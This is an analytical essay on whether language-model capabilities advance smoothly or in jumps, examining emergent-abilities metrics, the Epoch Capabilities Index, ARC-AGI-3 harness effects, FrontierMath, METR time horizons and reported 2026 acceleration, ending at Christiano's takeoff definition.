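A long argument about language models was mainly over whether all-or-nothing scoring explains sudden gains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. Their scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores of Google's LaMDA models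 rose sharply at 68 billion.

Another of their examples shows that the flat part of such a curve can mislead. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without the changes they had suggested, mainly because it was much larger.

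An ability that jumps with model size causes a jump over time only if developers skip the sizes in between, or if the ability appears within a very narrow range of sizes. Developers sometimes leave large gaps. The two largest models in the GPT-3 family that researchers could query in early 2023 had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a factor of 26 apart.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. They noted that requiring a long answer to match exactly could hide gradual improvement, and on six tasks they found that models were assigning more probability to the right answer well before their scores rose. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

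In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the case against emergence much more strongly. They started from a smooth curve in which a model's error on each token falls as a power of its number of parameters $N$:

$$p_{\text{token}} = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $p_{\text{token}}$ is the chance of getting one token right and $c$ is a constant. Raising $p_{\text{token}}$ to the power $L$ gives the chance that all $L$ tokens of an answer are right, and for long answers this produces the same abrupt rise as the published graphs. Counting wrong tokens instead gives roughly $L(1-p_{\text{token}})$, which changes smoothly.

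They then rescored real answers from GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by counting how many tokens separated each answer from the right one. The sudden gain disappeared, although the answers were the same. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance at exact answers. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that is right 0.5% of the time has about a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

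"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is correct. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those metrics. The paper's rescoring of the same model answers is better evidence because it changes only the metric.

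A smooth metric can also be misleading for multiple-choice questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), a reply by Du and colleagues, objects to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. Suppose four options are equally likely to be right, and the score adds up the squared errors over all four. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Part of a smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from a model becoming less overconfident, before it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

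Some jumps also remain when scoring gives partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, French–English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet as examples. The translation example is weaker than it looks because some of the evidence for it uses BLEU, a metric based on overlapping runs of words. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can change abruptly when errors fall only slightly.

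Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy questions got better, then worse, then better again. These changes offset each other for a while, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when results on the easy questions began improving again. A forecaster who looked only at the overall score would have had no trend to extrapolate before that rise.

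Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance also affects whether a jump appears. They trained hundreds of small models on addition problems with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point, yet at many sizes they fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. The share of models in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump by chance.

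The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. They saw a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters after resetting its last layers and retraining it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. So the metric does not create every jump. But repeating a frontier training run hundreds of times would be far too expensive, and nobody knows how often the largest models split in this way.

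*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported cases of emergence came from the analysis, not that emergence was impossible. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the scores are meant to measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering a task. Somebody who needs a working program or a correct tax return gets little from one that is 95% right. For that person, a rise from 12% to 82% on the whole task is a real change, even if accuracy on each step has risen only from 90% to 99%.

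How much that threshold matters depends on whether people can easily check the result. If they can, a system with a 12% success rate was already useful before its score rose, because ten independent attempts have about a 72% chance of producing at least one success. If wrong results are harmful or hard to spot, the system was not yet useful. Smooth metrics are generally better for predicting when a score will rise, while all-or-nothing metrics are often closer to what happens when people use the system. An argument about takeoff needs both, because a predictable improvement can still have sudden effects.

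### What composite indices smooth away

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which is higher when its questions are closer in difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a percentage. A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

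This method can compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and a new one has unknown difficulty, both with a slope of 1. If system A scores 88% on the old benchmark, its capability is about 2. If it scores 27% on the new one, which is log-odds of about −1, the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 3. If system B was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, its capability is also about 3. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

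The current index uses 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data, one version of GPT-5 mini scores 142 on the index, 78% on a mock mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. The index treats the two percentages as measurements of the same capability on an easier and a harder test.

The index removes the S-shape that makes steady progress look sudden, but it can also dilute a real jump. A system that improves sharply in mathematics but not elsewhere will gain less on the index than its mathematics scores would suggest. The formula gives each model a single number for capability, although companies specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on a test involving images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index.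 They lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the systems.

The difficulty of the newest and hardest tests can't be estimated well when every system scores near zero, because a very hard test and an even harder one produce almost the same scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Later results can correct this, but they may also change the index's capability estimates for older systems.

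An index can also show false breaks. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated progress with no acceleration, it found one anyway 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. With moderate noise and all the simulated models speeding up, it usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right given the false-alarm rate.

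### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

The games in ARC-AGI-3 stayed the same while the test conditions changed. Players have to discover each game's rules and goal for themselves, and the scores compare how efficiently a system uses its moves with how efficiently people do. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what information the model keeps between turns.

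ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests every company's models with the same Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. Scores from this harness are therefore the ones to compare over time.

| Date in 2026 | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March (as later rescored) | 0.50% | −5.29 |
| 24 July (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% | −0.84 |
| 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% | 0.52 |

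Whether OpenAI's Astra was a jump depends on the scale. Between March and July, the best score rose by about 7 percentage points a month. Extending that rate gives 40% for early September, which puts Astra about three months ahead of the trend. In log-odds, the score rose by 1.1 a month between March and July and by 1.0 a month over the next six weeks, so Astra was almost exactly on trend.

The log-odds calculation shouldn't settle the question either, because it rests on two earlier scores, one of them so close to zero that a small change in it would affect the result. An efficiency score also isn't a simple share of questions answered correctly, so there is less reason to expect steady progress to form a straight line in log-odds. The safest conclusion is that 62.7% looks like a leap in percentages but isn't clear evidence of a discontinuity.

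On its release day, Astra also scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of relying on the model's notes. The 37-point gap between this score and Astra's best score on the Standard harness, 62.7%, is therefore due to different test conditions, not progress over time. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even without extended reasoning, but its Standard score fell as low as 17.5% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. A fair comparison therefore has to hold both the harness and the amount of reasoning constant.

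Earlier that summer, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a large effect of this kind for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves. With both settings changed, it scored 38.3%. The gain was 1.4 in log-odds, about the same as the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the Standard harness. OpenAI ran the test itself and had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with Astra.

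Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

A better argument for a jump compares Astra's adapter score with Sol's 38.3%, the nearest earlier result, since both models kept their reasoning and had their histories condensed. At the same maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6%. That is a very large gain between two OpenAI models, but Sol played the public games and Astra a partly private set, and one earlier score doesn't establish a trend. Log-odds don't give a useful measure of the gain so close to 100%. Astra's adapter scores at two neighbouring reasoning settings were 98.4% and 99.9%, a difference of 2.8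 in log-odds. That is twice the log-odds gap between Opus 5 and Astra, but it would be absurd to conclude that the improvement was twice as large.

ARC Prize describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in frontier capabilities, and it had evidence besides the score. On the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Before launching the benchmark, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. That forecast was wrong, but without efficiency figures for earlier models, the error doesn't show that efficiency jumped.

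### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its corrected problems

Epoch AI revised the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, partway through its record of scores. The best score was about 5% on 50 problems when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% (98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) on a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch AI had released that June. The full revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers.

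Faulty problems can hide progress because a system may give the right answer and still get no credit. In the extreme case where 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get credit for, a system that could solve 90% of the sound ones would have scored only 52%. Its score would then have jumped to 90% when the problems were corrected, without any change in the system. Plotting scores from the two versions as one line could therefore show a break in June 2026 that came from the corrections.

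The correction can't explain most of the overall rise, though. In the same extreme case, the 5% from July 2025 would become about 9% of the sound problems, still far below 97.6%. AI systems went from solving very few of these problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

Those two scores are almost no help in determining how suddenly performance improved. In log-odds they are about −2.9 and 3.7, an average gain of nearly 0.5 a month. At that steady rate, the score would have passed 50% around the start of 2026 and taken only about nine months to go from 10% to 90%. But a single model that solved most of the tier at once would fit the same two scores. Telling which happened requires scores from the months in between, on one version of the problems and under the same conditions. The tier can no longer show a jump, because Astra left only about one problem in 43 unsolved.

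## Whether frontier AI left its trend between 2023 and 2026

Unlike FrontierMath Tier 4, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon have intermediate scores. Both get a new record every few months and go back at least to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Both show that progress sped up during 2024, but their results differ on whether there was also a jump. Results from autumn 2026 suggest that the pace may have changed again.

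### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability. Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The other two were Epoch AI's own indices. One combined results from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the hardest level of MATH, and the other used results from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to classify data.

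| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Reasoning models can start higher, improve faster, or both |
| Line with at most one break | Chosen by the Bayesian information criterion | The pace changes once or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | The pace rises very gradually |
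| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | The pace keeps rising, depending on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | The measure becomes infinite on a particular date |

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Like the later o3, they reason at length before answering.

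Epoch AI refitted every curve as each new result came in and tested it on later results. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. To check whether the ranking depended on one or two models, it also repeated the comparison with small parts of the data removed. It counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of those trials as one of the best.

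The full analysis was repeated on four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every calendar day a value, partly because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three measures best overall, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate. A single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 scores best.

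Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the WeirdML result. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted.

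The winning model also benefits from hindsight, even when it is tested on later data, because Epoch AI already knew which models had done well when it chose to give reasoning models a separate line. In June 2024, when Epoch AI's first fitting period for the ECI ended, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line or a quadratic, but not a line for reasoning models, because none had come out. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the "reasoning" label covers more than one change, since companies began using more computation to answer questions and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

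### Dating the change

Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate the date of the change without using any labels. It took the 17 models that had set ECI records since December 2021 and fitted two straight lines that had to meet. Of the 5,000 meeting points it tried, 8 April 2024 fit best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

The bent line had a Bayesian information criterion of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line (lower is better), which Epoch AI converts to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, those odds give the bend a probability of about 85%. The bent line also did better in about 80% of resampled datasets. This is decent evidence of a faster pace, but the date is much less certain, because the 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

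That interval ends before the first reasoning models came out, but this doesn't rule them out as a cause. The fit required the two lines to meet, so it couldn't include a jump and could only reach the higher level by starting to climb earlier. If reasoning models did bring a jump in September 2024, this method would tend to put the bend too early.

The data may also have made the date earlier. In the table behind this analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro is dated May 2024 and has a score of 132.3. A later table lists a May version of the model with a score of 127.2 and a September version with 132.7. If the earlier analysis gave the September version's score a May date, some of the progress of late 2024 appeared four months too soon.

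That later table comes from September 2026, when Epoch AI fitted separate lines to newer data for reasoning models and other models. Record scores had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. These are some of the scores.

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
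| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose by about 16 points in the ten months to December 2024. Reasoning models explain only part of that rise, because non-reasoning models also improved faster. The best non-reasoning score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 137.6 a year later, with GPT-4.5. That gain of about 11 points in a year is nearly twice the rate of Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, which averages that year with the flat year before it.

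### How far ahead of trend o1-mini was

The September 2024 record is a good example for the years-ahead formula because the result depends heavily on which earlier trend is used. o1-mini set the record on its release day with a score of 136.64, slightly above o1-preview's 135.77. The previous record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, set 84 days (0.23 years) earlier.

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record rose by 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The formula then gives

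$$D=\frac{136.64-130.00}{3.0}-0.23\approx 2.0\ \text{years}$$

Measured from Claude 3 Opus instead, the record had risen 3.49 points in 0.31 years, or 11.4 points a year, and the same formula gives 0.35 years.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.0 | 24 months |
| Epoch AI's fitted line for non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 8 months |
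| From Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11.4 | 4 months |

o1-mini is the same model in each row, but a two-year lead would be extraordinary in this field, while a four-month lead is about what one good release might achieve.

None of the three trends is obviously the right one. The window from GPT-4 starts just after a large step, as GPT-4 scored about 7 points above the GPT-3.5 of a year earlier. It then includes a year with hardly any progress, which makes the old trend look slow and whatever follows look dramatic. The window from Claude 3 Opus leaves out the flat year and uses less than four months of rapid gains as the baseline. Epoch AI's line uses ten records instead of two, but five of them were set after o1-mini, so nobody could have drawn the line when o1-mini came out.

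The estimate of o1-mini's lead is also uncertain because GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score were at the bottom of that range, the trend from GPT-4 would be 7.3 points a year and o1-mini would be only eight months ahead of it. If it were at the top, there would have been no progress before o1-mini, and the formula could not be used to calculate a lead.

A claim that a model was "two years ahead of trend" can depend on where the trend starts. Readers can check this by asking whether moving the start by a year changes the answer. If it does, the analyst should report a range. Analysts can also avoid starting the trend at a model known as a big advance.

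Comparing o1 with the later pace is a tougher test for a jump, because it allows for the slope having already changed. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record ECI score rose by 13.4 points a year. At that pace, it would have risen by 6.6 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but it rose by 12.7. So o1 was about five months ahead of the later pace, or about four if its true score was at the bottom of its interval. On the ECI, at least, there seems to have been a moderate jump in late 2024 as well as a change in slope.

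### METR's time horizon

METR's measure shows no such jump. In the same December 2025 analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 18.7 minutes on METR's original task suite. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview reached 22.2 minutes, a quarter of a doubling and slightly less than a seven-month doubling time would have produced. By December 2024, o1 had reached 39.2 minutes. That is 1.07 doublings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 180 days, almost exactly the pace METR later estimated on that suite for the whole period since 2023. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest jump (18 to 84 minutes for o1), but the central values don't show one.

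The slope changed on METR's measure. The December analysis dates the break to October 2024 and puts the speed-up at 40%, much less than the near-doubling it found on the ECI. METR's own estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | About 7 months |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
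| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days |

The pace more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, but some of that increase comes from a change in the tasks used to measure it. When METR (2026) introduced the larger task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early values and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth even though the models had not changed.

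The doubling times of 131 and 89 days differ because the fits start on different dates. Three years of doubling every 131 days gives about eight doublings, as does two years of doubling every 89 days. Fitted lines don't add up this neatly, but the two figures are consistent only if 2023 contributed very little, and the ECI is also flat that year. The same data can therefore be described as progress accelerating in 2024 or as progress resuming after a lull.

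Estimates of the doubling time that include data from 2026 are closer to four months. The website Globaia, which charts METR's data, gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onwards, using results up to April 2026. That is nearly the same as METR's January figure of 131 days, so adding results from the first months of 2026 didn't visibly speed up the trend measured from 2023. An acceleration would have been hard to detect, though, because the tasks had become almost too easy for the models.

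METR says measurements above 16 hours with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite are unreliable, and the curve used to estimate horizons shows why. The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a value of about 0.6. The next table uses that value for two hypothetical models, one with twice the horizon of the other.

| Task length | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 32-hour horizon |
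|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 70% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 60% |

Doubling the horizon raises the success rate on these tasks by only 8 to 10 percentage points. METR had about 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so that increase amounts to about two tasks. Solving two more tasks, or scoring two incorrectly, could therefore look like four months of progress. The two models would be easier to tell apart on a suite with many tasks lasting 50 or 100 hours, because their failures would show where each one's limit was.

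Claude Opus 4.6 shows the problem in a real result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in the two months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which looks like a jump, but the 80% horizon rose by only 6%, which looks like a slowdown. The 80% horizon is probably the safer guide here because it depends more on tasks of about an hour, of which there are many more. According to Understanding AI, METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

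The series also has gaps because METR lacks the capacity to evaluate every model and sometimes skips a release. A gain made over two releases can then appear as one step. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 suite should help with future models, but the new values can't simply be added to the old series.

### The record from GPT-5 to November 2026

The ECI is the better guide to the past year because it can add harder benchmarks. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since late 2024. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, projected 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's record score was therefore less than two months ahead of trend, even though the model made a very large gain on ARC-AGI-3 in percentage terms.

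Three weeks earlier, a comparison with the same line would have suggested a summer slowdown. In mid-August the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, two points below the projection. Astra's score would have contradicted that conclusion within a month.

The newest value is more unusual. On 10 November, Globaia showed Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with a score of 174, while Epoch AI's September trend line projected 168 for that week. If the two numbers are comparable, the model is about five months ahead of trend, at the top of the 90% interval, and the gap is the largest since the start of the reasoning era. They may not be comparable, because Globaia's chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122, four points lower than in September. Epoch AI has probably re-estimated the index since then, and a change that lowered GPT-4's score could also have raised those of the newest models. The September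 line needs to be refitted to the new scores before anyone can say how unusual 174 is.

If Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump, the record should go back to rising by 14 points a year and reach about 188 in November 2027. If the slope has doubled, the record should be closer to 202 by then.

METR's investigation of Anthropic gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' gains rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development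 amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with research, and was confident that Anthropic's training computation hadn't started growing faster. But Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

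Globaia reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 times for Anthropic's models to 1.4 times when METR adds other companies' models. METR gives two possible explanations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, some of its gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth for AI as a whole. If other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, the benchmarks overstate how capable the older frontier was, and 1.4 is too low.

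Epoch AI's public scores support the catching-up explanation, at least in part. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Between those dates, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose at 23 points a year, up from 14 over the previous year and a half, while the overall record rose at 17. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so these rates are imprecise, but Anthropic's best score clearly rose more than the record did.

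It is also disputed whether Anthropic's own gain was a steeper slope or a single step at Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Mythos used an unusually large amount of computation for its date, since leaked information described a new class of models larger than the Opus line. If so, progress might slow again in later models as computation returned to its trend. The post also suggests that Anthropic may optimise for the benchmarks in its internal index, which would inflate its scores.

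METR's finding about training computation is evidence against the first idea, though it concerns the speed-up as a whole and doesn't rule out one unusually large model. The unreleased models that Zvi pointed to are stronger evidence, because they kept gaining after Mythos. The estimate rose from about 1.7 times in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model to 1.9 as these models were added. But a model that finishes training in October may not come out until the next year, so the fit must use the same kind of date for released and unreleased models. Using release dates for the older models and completion dates for the newer ones would be enough to create some apparent acceleration.

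The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that two models had "substantially exceeded both" of the trends it had previously fitted to AI performance on hacking tasks. It added that it was too early to say whether this was a new trend. That caution seems right, because a one-time jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look the same at first.

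### Which description fits

A rough check against the ECI suggests that progress did not follow a quadratic curve, in which the pace rises by the same amount each year. A single upward curve would be the simplest account because it needs no dates or labels for breaks, and Epoch AI itself says that real accelerations may be more continuous than a model with one breakpoint allows. The ECI record rose by 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 14.8 from o1-mini to GPT-5. On a quadratic, it would have risen by about 23 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, but it rose by 14.9.

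Between late 2024 and mid-2026 the ECI was close to a straight line, which fits a change of slope much better than a steadily bending curve. The check isn't decisive, because GPT-4's uncertain score affects the first rate and a gentler curve would predict less than 23. If the November record holds up after a refit, the curve will also look better than it did in June.

Combining steady trends can also produce an upward bend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Steady growth at different rates could explain this rise, since OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by about 10 times. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while the other starts with 10% and grows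 10 times. Their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

Something similar can happen to a frontier score. If reasoning models have improved faster than other models from the start, the frontier score would begin rising faster once they took the lead, even though each group stayed on its own trend. On this account, the faster improvement in 2024 is real and matters to anyone affected by the best available model, but another acceleration would require another new method. The speed-up among non-reasoning models in 2024 is hard to explain on this account, since their trend should have stayed the same.

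Another possibility is that progress sped up only on tasks with checkable answers. Companies can use such tasks directly in reinforcement learning because software can mark each attempt. These tasks include mathematics and much of programming, which make up most of the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study. Infobae reports that the Anthropic index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

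The WeirdML result doesn't fit well with the claim that progress sped up on tasks that software can check. Software marks WeirdML answers by measuring how accurately the submitted code classifies data, yet progress on that benchmark kept its old pace. Epoch AI gives a narrower explanation, that companies hadn't trained for work with few attempts and no tools. This suggests that progress sped up where companies concentrated their training, and that checkable tasks were easier to concentrate on. Testing the wider claim would require several years of comparable scores on work that people have to judge, such as legal advice or research plans, and none of the four measures provides them.

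Comparing slopes also assumes that equal steps on a scale mean equal amounts of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability works this way, and compares the ECI to IQ. A score of 160 is higher than one of 150, but the ten points between them don't necessarily represent as much improvement as the ten between 130 and 140. If a point near 160 were worth half as much as a point near 130, then 14 points a year now would represent the same progress as 7 points a year in 2023, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

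The objection can't be fully answered, because equal steps on the ECI are equal only in log-odds of success on its benchmarks. But it is weaker when different scales agree. METR's horizon, which is measured in human working time, also shows faster progress after 2024, though the speedup is smaller. If errors in the scales caused both speedups, they would have to distort both scales in the same direction over the same period. That could happen, since both contain many programming tasks, but a real change in pace is a more natural explanation.

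A 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute measured progress in a different unit, "effective compute", which is the factor by which developers would have had to increase an older model's computation, using the methods of its time, to match a newer model. The survey asked for the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20% among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten superforecasters.

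The survey's definition leaves it to an imagined panel of experts to judge whether two very different models perform equally well. But the question fixes the baseline and the length of the comparison in advance, so nobody can later choose the window that gives the most dramatic answer. METR estimates that the pace doubled at Anthropic, but even if every company had matched that for two years, it would fall short of this threshold.

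For 2024, a lasting increase in slope has the best support, because it appears on both the ECI and METR's horizon whether or not one also allows for a jump. The size of the increase is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates for the ECI range from a little under twice the old rate to more than twice, while the speed-up on METR's horizon was about 40%. The evidence for an additional jump comes from the ECI and the mathematics index, but METR's values for o1-preview and o1 are evidence against a general jump. For 2026, the evidence for a second increase is good at one company but still limited for the frontier as a whole.

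## What each takeoff theory predicts

The steeper slope since 2024 is evidence about takeoff only if one theory made it more probable than the others did. The positions of Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and two research groups, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts, cover most of the debate. Christiano's main prediction is about the world economy and AI Impacts' is about jumps in measured performance, while the other two positions are mostly about what happens once AI can do AI research.

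### Christiano's doubling test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one. By its definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it doubles.

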